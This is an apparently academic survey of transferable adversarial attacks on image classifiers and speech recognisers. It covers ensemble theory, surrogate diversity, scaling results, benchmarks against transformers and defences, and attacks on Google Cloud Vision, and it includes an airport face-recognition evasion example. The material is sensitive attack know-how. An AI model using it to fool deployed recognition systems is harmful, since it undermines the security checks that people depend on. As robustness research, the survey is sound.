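Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned this analogy into a theory of untargeted attacks. They assume that surrogates and victims all come from one distribution of trained models. Let $L_P(x)$ be the average loss on image $x$ over that whole distribution, and $L_E(x)$ the average over the attacker's $N$ surrogates. The ideal altered image $x^*$ has the highest $L_P$ within the budget, but the attacker can only compute $L_E$. The transferability error is the shortfall that results:

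$$TE(x) = L_P(x^*) - L_P(x)$$

An error of zero means that no other image within the budget would do more damage to models in general. Yao and colleagues prove that the error is at most twice the largest gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$ on any image. An attack therefore transfers well if the surrogates are a good guide to other models on every image it could produce.

### Vulnerability and diversity

For a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, Yao and colleagues split the squared loss into two parts. Let $f(x)$ be a model's score for the image and $\bar f(x)$ the average score over all models. Then

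$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] = \big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\, f(x)$$

The first term, which they call vulnerability, measures how far the average score is from the true label. The second, diversity, measures how much the models disagree about the altered image. An untargeted attacker wants a high loss, so both terms help. Yao and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse, though they warn that no attack can maximise both terms at once.

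The experiments testing the split used 54 small networks for each of three datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), one for each combination of six designs, three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight regularisation. The victim was a larger network, a ResNet-18. As the attack took more steps, its success rate and the loss rose. The success rate also rose as the ensemble grew to 18 models.

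These results support using more surrogates, but they are weak evidence about diversity. The variance was about a tenth of the loss in the first experiment. In the second, on CIFAR-10, it was about a hundredth of the vulnerability term, and it sometimes fell as the ensemble grew even though success kept rising. The split is an algebraic identity, so no experiment could contradict it.

A higher loss also doesn't always mean that more models are wrong. In the invented example below, the true label is $+1$, the attacker wants $-1$, and each model outputs the label that matches the sign of its score.

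| Scores of four models | Variance | Squared distance from $+1$ | Squared distance from $-1$ | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| −1.5, −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2 |

The average score is −0.5 in both of the first two rows, but disagreement raises the loss for the true label from 2.25 to 3.25. A higher loss means better transfer under the theory, even though the image fools two models instead of four.

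### The same split for a targeted attack

Yao and colleagues do not work out the targeted case, but it follows from the same algebra. Let $f(x)$ now be a list of scores, one per label, and let $t$ be the list the attacker wants, with 1 for the target label and 0 for the others. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-t\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar f(x)-t\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-\bar f(x)\rVert^2$$

A targeted attacker wants this loss to be low, so disagreement between models now hurts the attack. In the first two rows of the table, disagreement raises the squared distance to the target from 0.25 to 1.25.

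With two labels, though, untargeted and targeted attacks are the same task, so disagreement between models can't help one and hurt the other. Its effect depends on the average score. Disagreement reduces the number of fooled models by two in the first two rows, where the average model is already fooled, and increases it by two in the last two rows, where the average model isn't.

When there are many labels, an untargeted attack can succeed on every model even if the models choose different wrong labels, but a targeted attack succeeds only on those that choose the target label. Suppose four models label an altered photograph of a dog "wolf", "cat", "fox" and "bus". An untargeted attack has succeeded on all four, but a targeted attack aiming for "bus" has succeeded on only one.

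The result also holds for cross-entropy. Yao and colleagues prove a second version of their split that uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Applied to a target label, it gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \big(-\log p_{k,t}\big) = -\log \bar p_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\Vert\, p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the list of probabilities from surrogate $k$, and $\bar p$ is the list from the combined classifier with averaged logits. Averaging the losses is therefore the same as averaging the logits and adding a penalty for disagreement. In the earlier example, two surrogates each gave "bus" a probability of 0.40 but favoured different rivals. Their average loss is 0.92, of which 0.33 is the combined classifier's loss and 0.59 is the penalty for disagreement.

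In an untargeted attack, the sign flips, so the extra term rewards disagreement. Dong and colleagues found that averaging losses worked less well than averaging logits in untargeted attacks, so rewarding disagreement does not seem to have helped. The penalty may be more useful in a targeted attack.

### Different models that agree

"Diversity" can mean that the surrogates differ in design and training, or that they classify the finished image differently. A targeted attacker should want varied surrogates that all assign the target label to the image. If very different models do so, the image probably does not depend on the quirks of any one of them.

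Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, built an attack, M3D, on this idea. They prove that a targeted attack's error on the victim is at most the sum of three quantities:

- its error on a surrogate
- the largest disagreement between any two accurate classifiers on the altered images
- a minor term

M3D trains an image generator to alter photographs so that two surrogates both predict the target and give similar outputs. Meanwhile, it keeps training the surrogates to classify ordinary photographs correctly but to give outputs that differ as much as possible on the altered ones.

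The table shows targeted success rates, in per cent, at a perturbation limit of 16 levels. All the surrogates started as ResNet-50s.

| Victim | One fixed surrogate | Two trainable surrogates | Full M3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 71.3 | 76.9 | 92.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.7 | 85.1 | 94.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.4 | 79.5 | 93.9 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 24.2 | 31.5 | 65.4 |

Replacing one fixed surrogate with two trainable ones added 1 to 7 percentage points. Training the surrogates to disagree and the generator to reduce their disagreement added another 9 to 34, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. M3D caused errors about as often as an earlier generator-based attack, but produced the chosen label much more often. This fits the idea that agreement between surrogates matters most when the attacker needs a particular label.

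Separating the two meanings also helps with a dispute that Yao and colleagues attribute to the trade-off between vulnerability and diversity. Some researchers recommend more diverse surrogates, while SVRE and AdaEA are designed to reduce differences between surrogates' gradients. But SVRE and AdaEA don't change the surrogates, so an attacker can choose very different models and still use either method to find an image that works on all of them.

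### A bound that shrinks with the number of models

To estimate how much an ensemble attack can overfit, Yao and colleagues adapt a standard tool from learning theory, Rademacher complexity. They give each surrogate $k$ a random sign $\sigma_k$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and look for an image with a high loss on the "plus" models and a low loss on the "minus" models:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_x \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sigma_k\, \ell(f_k(x),y)\Big]$$

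If such an image exists for almost any choice of signs, then success on the surrogates is weak evidence of success elsewhere. For simple networks with $l$ layers, they prove that

$$\mathcal{R}_N \leq \frac{\big(\sqrt{2 l \ln 2}+1\big)\,B\,W}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $B$ limits the size of the input and $W$ grows with the size of the surrogates' weights. Using four times as many surrogates halves this limit. Surrogates with smaller weights also lower it. In a test on ImageNet, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned three surrogates in a way that shrank their weights, which raised the untargeted success of a momentum attack from 66.0% to 68.9% on ResNet-50 and from 37.3% to 39.0% on a vision transformer.

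For independent surrogates, the full bound on the transferability error holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$TE \leq 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{36\beta^2}{N}\ln\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{\delta}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest possible loss, so the error can never exceed $\beta$. With 64 surrogates and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone is about $1.63\beta$, so the bound rules nothing out. This term drops below $\beta$ only with more than 170 independent surrogates. The theory gives a reason to expect more surrogates to help, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how much they will help in ensembles of realistic size.

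### From 1 surrogate to 64

*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (by Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the 2017 experiment) reports the largest test of ensemble size on image classifiers. The researchers collected 64 classifiers and attacked randomly chosen ensembles of 1 to 64 of them. The seven victim models included Swin transformers and ConvNeXt and ResNeXt networks.

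One experiment altered 100 photographs with five target labels: cat, car, ship, deer and bird. To limit conflict between the models' gradients, it used the Common Weakness Attack with random frequency changes, for 40 iterations at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

The targeted success rate on the victims rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of surrogates:

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log N + C$$

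Under this rule, every doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps as much as going from 1 to 2. For a given target, Liu and colleagues report that $\alpha$ depends only on the victim's architecture, while $C$ also depends on the attack settings. Small ensembles gave erratic results because much depended on which models they contained.

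The paper's text gives no values for $\alpha$ and $C$, but it reports an improvement of more than 30% against ordinary classifiers. If this is the gain in percentage points from 1 surrogate to 64, the six doublings added an average of at least five points each.

The mean squared error of the fitted lines was between 0.0023 and 0.0040, depending on the target, so the lines typically miss the measured rates by about 5 or 6 percentage points. With 100 photographs, chance alone produces a typical error of 5 points when the true rate is 50%, so the lines fit about as well as the data allows.

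Other curves would fit too, and a straight line must eventually stop fitting because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The next table compares a made-up line, which starts at 20% and gains 8 points each time the number of surrogates doubles, with an S-shaped (logistic) curve that has the same values at 1 and 64 surrogates.

| Surrogates | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
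| 4 | 36% | 34% |
| 16 | 52% | 51% |
| 64 | 68% | 68% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 90% |
| 2,048 | 108% | 93% |

Up to 64 surrogates, the two differ by little more than 2 points, which is less than the typical error of the published fits. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between them, although they predict very different results for larger ensembles. Liu and colleagues had to cut the perturbation limit to 2/255 in untargeted attacks because success otherwise quickly reached the 100% ceiling.

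Larger ensembles also made the perturbations look more like the target. In a separate demonstration with all 64 surrogates and a very large perturbation limit of 64/255, the altered images showed cat fur, vehicle tyres, cargo on ships, deer antlers and birds' feathers. Liu and colleagues think this suggests that the attack finds features the models share rather than weaknesses of individual surrogates, but the resemblance does not show what causes transfer.

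### Why 64 models are not 64 independent samples

Liu and colleagues also prove that the altered image approaches the ideal one at a rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$ and its excess loss shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The proof assumes that the surrogates are drawn independently from the population of models the attacker wants to fool. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their ImageNet classifiers do not meet this condition and that the theorem does not directly explain the line they measured.

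The theorem would predict smaller reductions in loss from each successive doubling. If excess loss is proportional to $1/N$, going from 1 surrogate to 2 removes half of it, while going from 32 to 64 removes only a sixty-fourth of the original amount. This does not imply equal gains from every doubling, though success rates and losses need not change in step.

The result also applies only to extremely large ensembles. For cross-entropy, the predicted excess loss is about $D/(2N)$, where $D$ is the number of values in the image and $N$ is the number of surrogates. With 150,528 values and 64 surrogates, this is about 1,176, but the losses in the experiments were usually between 0 and 10.

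The assumption of independent sampling has two problems. One is that the victim may come from a different population than the surrogates. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* gives the example of a ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision transformer victim. Both may learn from the same images, but they differ in architecture and training strategy. The paper warns that bounds that ignore this shift can mislead, and it adds a term for the difference between the two populations. Adding more surrogates of the same kind would not reduce that term.

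The other problem is that surrogates resemble one another. The 64 classifiers include eight RegNets, seven VGG networks and six EfficientNets. Suppose the errors that come from each surrogate's quirks have a correlation of $\rho$ between any two surrogates. Averaging over $N$ of them then reduces the error as much as averaging over this many independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

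With a correlation $\rho$ of only 0.1, 64 surrogates are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more could never raise that number above ten. Choosing models that differ more lowers $\rho$ and raises this limit.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how much the choice of surrogates can matter. They started with three convolutional models (ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and VGG-11), then added a fourth and used three of the four at each step. The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent.

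| Added surrogate | MobileNet-v2 (convolutional victim) | PiT (transformer victim) | DeiT (transformer victim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 66.3 | 58.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 69.9 | 63.7 |
| DenseNet-201 | 96.9 | 73.8 | 66.9 |
| ViT, a transformer | 97.1 | 77.9 | 84.4 |
| CaiT, a transformer | 96.8 | 84.0 | 93.8 |

The choice made almost no difference for the convolutional victim, which the attack already fooled nearly every time. Against DeiT, which is a transformer, adding another convolutional network to the ensemble raised the success rate by 5 to 8 points, while adding a transformer raised it by 26 to 35. The added transformer may have helped as much because it resembles DeiT as because it differs from the other surrogates. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design can still use a varied ensemble to raise the chance that at least one surrogate resembles the victim.

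### Many variants of one network

Collecting dozens of trained models takes time, memory and, for unusual tasks, a good deal of training. A self-ensemble avoids much of this by making variants of one trained network. There are several ways to do it:

- Ghost Networks, a method from 2020, randomly switches off neurons inside the network. New random choices give a new variant, so one network can supply a vast number of them without further training.
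- LGV saves copies of the weights during extra training.
- Bayesian methods replace the single set of weights with a probability distribution over sets that are plausible given the training data. The attacker can draw as many networks from it as they like.

Random resizing works in a similar way, because a classifier that first resizes its input is a slightly different classifier. An attack that resizes the image differently at every step therefore attacks a series of related models.

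Variants can also strengthen an attack on an ensemble of separate networks. In untargeted tests by Yang and colleagues, a momentum attack on four surrogates succeeded 45.2% of the time, averaged over eight victim models. With Ghost variants of the surrogates, the attack succeeded 53.3% of the time and took about a third longer.

But variants of one network share its architecture and much of what it learned, so their errors are highly correlated. Averaging over them can remove only the quirks that differ between variants. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) includes a comparison suggesting that separate networks help more. One of the attacks it tests uses an ensemble of 28 members, made up of several saved checkpoints of each surrogate. The attack succeeded more often when the members came from eight different networks instead of six, even though this left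 fewer checkpoints per network. The particular networks added may explain some of the gain. Wang and colleagues describe variants of a few base networks as a practical compromise between diversity and the effort of training.

### Changing the surrogates at every step

Someone who can download many models may still lack the memory or time to attack them all at once. Yang and colleagues point out that an attack does not have to use the same surrogates at every iteration. Their Selective Ensemble Attack randomly picks a few models from a larger pool, averages their logits, takes one step and picks again. The memory and time needed for each step depend on how many models it uses, not on the size of the pool.

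If the attack draws $m$ models from a pool of $s$ at each of $T$ iterations, the expected number of different models it uses is

$$s\left(1-\Big(\frac{s-m}{s}\Big)^{T}\right)$$

Drawing 4 models from a pool of 20 at each of 10 iterations uses about 18 different models in total. Momentum combines their gradients across iterations. With the momentum setting that Yang and colleagues use, earlier gradients never decay, so later steps reflect nearly the whole pool.

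The next table shows the average untargeted success rate (%) across eight victim models at a perturbation limit of 16 levels. Using all 20 models at every step takes about five times as much computation as either of the other two options.

| Base attack | Same 4 models throughout | 4 of 20, redrawn at each step | All 20 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 72.6 | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| Translation | 79.0 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
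| Random resizing | 86.5 | 90.6 | 96.8 |
| Random frequency changes | 92.6 | 95.9 | 97.7 |

Redrawing raised success by an average of 8.5 percentage points across the eight base attacks tested. The gain was smallest for base attacks that already transferred well. Drawing models without repeats until all had been used helped a little more. With two models per step and momentum, this raised success from 83.5% to 85.5%, as the expected number of different models used rose from 13 to 20.

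With momentum, the method also beat SVRE, AdaEA, SMER and the Common Weakness Attack, which took longer and reached 73.2% to 80.4%. However, those attacks used only four models throughout, so this comparison mainly shows the value of a larger pool. In separate tests, Yang and colleagues improved results further by combining the Selective Ensemble Attack with each of these methods.

The success rate kept rising as the pool grew from 4 models to 40, but more slowly after 20. A logarithmic rule would predict a similar slowdown, because going from 4 to 20 is more than two doublings and going from 20 to 40 is only one. The rise probably also slowed because the rate can't exceed 100%.

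The evidence for targeted attacks is thinner. Yang and colleagues used a pool of four surrogates, ran 100 iterations, and tested on four adversarially trained victims. A fixed set of three surrogates produced the chosen label 22.1% of the time on average. Redrawing three of the four at each step raised this to 33.1%, and redrawing only two still gave 30.4% with about a third less computing time. Some of this gain must come from the fourth surrogate, which the fixed set leaves out. In a similar untargeted test, redrawing three of four surrogates did exactly as well as using all four at every step.

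## Tests on unfamiliar architectures, defended models and speech

Most of the victim models so far were undefended image classifiers, and many had the same architecture as one of the surrogates. Adversarial examples made with plain ensembles of convolutional networks almost never produce the chosen label on vision transformers or strongly defended classifiers. Some newer attacks do much better on transformers, but hardly any succeed against strong defences.

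### Thirteen victims under common settings

Wang and colleagues ran each attack in their 2026 benchmark on the same 1,000 photographs, which come with a target label for each image. The perturbation limit was 16/255, and targeted attacks ran for 300 iterations. The victims fall into three groups:

- four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3)
- four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Swin and Visformer, which also has convolutional layers)
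- five defences, which are an adversarially trained network, randomized smoothing (a vote over many noisy copies of the image) and three methods that clean the image first (HGD, NRP and DiffPure)

The table gives percentage success rates on the undefended networks. "Bayesian" stands for the Bayesian self-ensemble described earlier. SASD-WS is a method for improving a surrogate before the attack.

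| Network | Plain ensemble, any wrong label | Plain ensemble, chosen label | Bayesian, any wrong label | Bayesian, chosen label | SASD-WS, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 97.1 | 90.5 |
| VGG-16 | 100.0 | 40.4 | 99.9 | 85.3 | 82.2 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 84.6 | 78.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 96.5 | 39.4 | 66.8 |
| ViT | 32.2 | 0.0 | 53.7 | 14.8 | 18.3 |
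| PiT | 52.6 | 0.6 | 60.7 | 27.1 | 27.2 |
| Visformer | 67.5 | 0.9 | 87.3 | 68.5 | 64.5 |
| Swin | 65.3 | 0.9 | 82.1 | 52.3 | 41.8 |

On the four transformers, the plain ensemble attack caused errors on 54% of images on average but produced the attacker's chosen label on only 0.6%. Bayesian sampling produced the chosen label on 41% and SASD-WS on 38%.

Wang and colleagues rank SASD-WS first among the targeted ensemble methods because it has the highest average over all 13 models (42.2%, against 40.5% for Bayesian sampling). That average includes the surrogates, so it does not measure transfer. The plain ensemble averages 26.2%, and almost all of that comes from the four convolutional networks.

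### Which surrogates the targeted attacks used

Wang and colleagues state that they used all four convolutional networks as surrogates for the untargeted ensembles, but they don't name the surrogates for the targeted ones. The plain ensemble's results suggest that VGG-16 was held out, since the other three networks predicted the chosen label about 99% of the time and VGG-16 predicted it 40.4% of the time.

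But VGG-16 could also have been a surrogate that the attack neglected. Wang and colleagues describe the plain method as averaging the models' probabilities, though they do not confirm that they used this average in the targeted test. That average gives little weight to a surrogate on which the attack has made much less progress than on the others. The 40.4% may therefore reflect either transfer to an unseen model or an unfinished attack on a surrogate.

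The methods may not have used the same surrogates. RFCoA, an attack designed for physical objects, succeeded more than 98% of the time on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 but 5.9% of the time on MobileNet-v2. If a low rate means that a network was not used to craft the attack, RFCoA and the plain ensemble held out different networks. In that case, the results compare whole set-ups rather than just ways of combining models.

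The targeted results for SVRE and AdaEA, two methods that reduce conflict between gradients, are even harder to interpret. SVRE produced the chosen label 9% to 50% of the time on the four convolutional networks. AdaEA reached 78.2% on Inception-v3 but at most 19.9% on the other three. In the untargeted test, both methods fooled each of the four networks at least 98% of the time.

At least some of these networks were presumably surrogates, so the targeted attacks mostly failed even on models used to create them. The settings are a likely cause, because the developers of both methods had tuned them for untargeted attacks. AdaEA's adaptive weights may have concentrated on Inception-v3, which would explain its pattern of results. These low rates are not good evidence that reducing gradient conflict harms targeted transfer.

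The plain ensemble's failure on transformers is more credible because a separate experiment with a stronger attack had nearly the same result. In *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks with Model Self-Enhancement*, Wu, Ou and colleagues (2024) attacked six convolutional networks at once, using momentum, translation and random resizing. The resulting images made two sizes of ViT predict the chosen label only 3.1% and 1.5% of the time.

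### Improving the surrogates before combining them

Wu and colleagues developed SASD-WS because they suspected that perturbations overfit surrogates that generalise poorly. The method improves a surrogate in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the network on ImageNet. Before each update, shift the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, and compute the gradient there. This favours weights whose loss stays low under small changes.
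2. Train the original network to reproduce the copy's output probabilities, with the same shift before each update.
3. Multiply the weights of the convolutional layers by 0.93.

The last step is a cheap substitute for an ensemble of randomly pruned networks, each with 7% of its convolutional weights set to zero. The average weights of these networks are 0.93 times the originals. If $\bar\omega$ is the average and network $i$ has weights $\bar\omega + \eta_i$, then

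$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(\bar\omega+\eta_i) \approx f(\bar\omega) + \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \eta_i\Big)\cdot\nabla f(\bar\omega) = f(\bar\omega)$$

because the differences $\eta_i$ average to zero. One network with scaled weights can then replace the whole ensemble.

The approximation requires small differences, but here $\eta_i$ is typically $\sqrt{0.93 \times 0.07} \approx 0.26$ times as long as the original weights. The scaling may therefore help for some other reason.

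With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, SASD-WS raised the targeted success rate on Inception-v3 from 7.8% to 70.3%. LGV, which attacks 40 saved versions of the surrogate, reached 54.5%. The next table gives targeted success rates in per cent for six surrogates (three ResNets and three Inception-family networks) before and after each improvement.

| Victim | Six ordinary networks | With LGV | With SASD-WS |
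|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.5 | 13.0 | 25.1 |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder | 16.3 | 59.4 | 58.7 |
| CLIP with a ViT-L/14 image encoder | 3.2 | 28.4 | 34.7 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 0.0 | 8.1 | 16.6 |

Both methods need extra training on ImageNet, but neither adds a new architecture to the ensemble. The lack of a transformer among the surrogates is therefore not the only cause of the low rates in the first column.

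### One surrogate with a better attack

Several attacks that used only ResNet-50 also did far better against transformers than the plain ensemble did. The table gives their targeted success rates in the benchmark as percentages.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 22.8 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 24.7 | 10.5 |
| Clean feature mixup | 54.2 | 46.9 | 21.6 | 38.1 | 63.7 | 46.0 |
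| Everywhere scheme | 64.2 | 44.5 | 23.0 | 46.0 | 72.6 | 54.7 |
| L2T | 80.5 | 79.4 | 41.5 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 84.3 |

Clean feature mixup randomly blends the altered image's internal features with those of ordinary images, so the evidence for the target must be strong enough to remain despite the interference. L2T learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each iteration, and it averaged a 74% success rate on the four transformers.

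Wang and colleagues write that the everywhere scheme performed best among the transformation attacks, but L2T equals or beats it on all 13 models in their results. They also say that attacks designed for targeted use generally do better than the others, but L2T is an untargeted method that they adapted.

They warn against ranking methods from different categories, since an attacker can combine them. L2T could also run on an ensemble, and attacks that average gradients over several transformed copies of an image need more computation per iteration. Still, attacking a single ResNet-50 was enough to make transformers give the chosen label for most images. Attacking a plain ensemble may produce perturbations that don't depend on the quirks of individual networks but still depend on those its convolutional surrogates share. Strong transformations may remove some of that dependence too.

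### Defended models

The next table shows success rates in per cent on the five defended models.

| Attack and goal | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomized smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble, any wrong label | 43.4 | 63.0 | 31.4 | 93.8 | 20.6 |
| Plain ensemble, chosen label | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bayesian, chosen label | 0.3 | 56.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
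| L2T, chosen label | 0.2 | 86.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| OPS, chosen label | 45.2 | 70.0 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 39.1 |

The adversarially trained model gave the attacker's chosen label at most 0.3% of the time for every targeted attack in the benchmark except OPS. HGD was a much weaker defense and resisted L2T no better than an undefended network.

The untargeted rate of 43.4% on the adversarially trained model overstates the ensemble's effect. Even the weakest attacks in the benchmark scored 38% to 40% there, so the model probably mislabels about that share of the photographs without any attack. The contrast between untargeted and targeted attacks is real with NRP. After NRP cleaned the plain ensemble's images, the classifier still mislabeled 93.8% of the untargeted ones but gave the chosen label to none of the targeted ones.

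The results for OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, conflict with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that all these attacks have limited effect on defences. They are also odd, because OPS reached 45.2% on the adversarially trained model but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. The scores for the defended models may count any wrong label as a success, since all five are in the range that good untargeted attacks achieve. Until someone repeats the test, the OPS results are weak evidence that targeted attacks can get past these defences.

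Near-zero success rates on defended models may also depend on the surrogates. The adversarially trained Inception-v3 gave the chosen label for 16.6% of the images that Wu and colleagues made on their improved ensemble. In the benchmark's untargeted tests, an attack called DRA made the adversarially trained model misclassify 70.8% of images. DRA fine-tunes its surrogate to follow the distribution of real images more closely.

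### Unlikely labels and a commercial service

In their test of an ensemble with no models related to the victim, Zhao and colleagues also tried the Poincaré loss, which sometimes did worst. In another test, they varied the target's rank among the labels predicted for the original photograph. The second-ranked label is the easiest target, and the 1,000th is the least likely label. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent.

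| Loss | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9 | 76.7 | 49.7 | 43.1 | 37.0 | 25.1 |
| Poincaré with triplet loss | 82.6 | 77.6 | 58.4 | 53.6 | 49.1 | 38.2 |
| Logit loss | 83.8 | 81.3 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 65.1 | 52.8 |

From the easiest to the hardest targets, the success rate drops by 65 percentage points with cross-entropy and by 31 with the logit loss. A researcher who tested only second-place labels would conclude that cross-entropy was the best of the three. The decline also fits the earlier finding that when victim models make errors, they tend to choose labels they already rank high.

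In Zhao and colleagues' test on Google Cloud Vision, the logit loss produced the target label more often than cross-entropy did (18% against 7%). It was no better at removing the true label, which disappeared from Google's list for 51% of the images with either loss.

### What makes attacks look stronger than they are

Related architectures and easy targets can raise success rates and hide differences between attacks. Stopping attacks early can also make comparisons misleading. In an easy test by Zhao and colleagues, where the ensemble included models related to each victim, the Poincaré loss had a higher success rate than cross-entropy after 20 iterations (56.8% against 51.6%) but a lower one after 100 (84.4% against 87.7%).

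Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test images that nobody could send to a real system. An attack computes fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores whole brightness levels. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, with a root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) of about 0.29 levels. This change is minor when the perturbation limit is 16 levels but could matter when it is 2. Saving as JPEG also discards fine detail. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each image in a standard format before testing it.

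The version of a network's weights can also change the results. Torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained networks, now supplies ResNets trained with stronger data augmentation, which makes them more robust. Wang and colleagues recommend these newer weights.

Different weights may be one reason why two tests of the logit loss disagree. Zhao and colleagues report a 62.7% success rate for transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, while Wang and colleagues report 22.8% with the same limit and number of iterations. In Wang and colleagues' newer test, the attack succeeded only 57.2% of the time on ResNet-50 itself, whereas in the older test it almost always succeeded on the surrogate. The image transformations may also have differed. Success rates from separate papers are therefore unreliable for ranking attacks, even when the main settings match.

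### Predicting the fate of one example

A success rate is an average over a set of images, but some attackers have only one attempt. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, give the example of a person trying to pass an airport's face-recognition system undetected, for whom an 80% chance of success would be unacceptable because of the consequences of failure. They argue that such an attacker needs to know whether one particular example will transfer, and that this is practically impossible to predict.

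To test this, Katzir and Elovici gave the attacker almost complete knowledge of the victim models. The surrogate and 100 victims had the same design, training method and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights. For each of 1,000 MNIST digits, they made 100 adversarial examples on the surrogate and tested each one on every victim. They counted transfer as targeted if the victim gave the same wrong label as the surrogate.

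On average, an example fooled 8% of the victims and got the matching label from 2%. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, with 100 source images and a larger network, the averages were 36% and 23%.

Katzir and Elovici then made matching sets of CIFAR-10 examples on two surrogates that also differed only in their starting weights. The two surrogates led to the same outcome for 82% of the targeted results, mostly because neither example transferred. When they left out the examples that fooled no victim, agreement fell to 14% for targeted transfer and 27% for untargeted. Even training a surrogate in the same way as the victim did not make it a reliable predictor of whether a particular example would transfer.

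Results on one type of victim were also a poor predictor of results on another. The MNIST examples fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees, 74% of the time, but an example's success on the neural networks correlated only weakly (0.24) with its success on the forests.

These experiments probably understate how well an attacker could do. Katzir and Elovici used an attack that stays very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, and examples that barely fool the surrogate tend to transfer badly. They did not test ensemble attacks, which push an image into a region that several models classify the same way.

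The source image also had a strong effect. In the first test, the standard deviation of untargeted rates was 0.02 among examples made from the same digit and 0.18 among all examples. An attacker who can choose the image could therefore improve the odds of success, but not guarantee it.

An attacker who can tolerate failed attempts has much less need to predict which images will work. If each image independently had an 18% chance of succeeding, the success rate on Google Cloud Vision, at least one of ten would succeed 86% of the time ($1 - 0.82^{10}$). Failures on the same system are likely to be correlated, which would lower this figure.

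### Why chosen transcripts rarely transfer

In speech recognition, the attacker alters a recording so that the system transcribes a chosen sentence. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, notes that most researchers who had tested the transfer of examples made by gradient-based optimisation reported failure. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, by Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, investigates the causes.

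The speech recognition systems in these tests split a recording into short overlapping frames and compute a fixed set of sound features for each one. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one frame to the next, helps assign a character to every frame. The system then merges repeated characters to form words, so "hheellllo" becomes "hello".

Abdullah and colleagues first experimented with DeepSpeech, a full-sized recogniser, but transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed. They therefore built a small system that recognises the spoken numbers one to nine and trained five copies in the same way. Their attack penalised large changes to the audio but set no fixed limit. A chosen number transferred between copies 42% of the time. They then changed one part of the system at a time and retrained it:

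| Change to the system | Targeted success on other copies |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits in place of audio | 19% |
| Trainable layers in place of fixed sound features | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four numbers per recording instead of one | 4% |

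The largest gain came from replacing the sequence of characters with a single label, which turns the task into ordinary classification. With a sequence, a few wrong frames can make the transcript wrong. The result for images is weak evidence about ordinary image classifiers, because Abdullah and colleagues flattened each image into a row of values and processed it as if it were sound.

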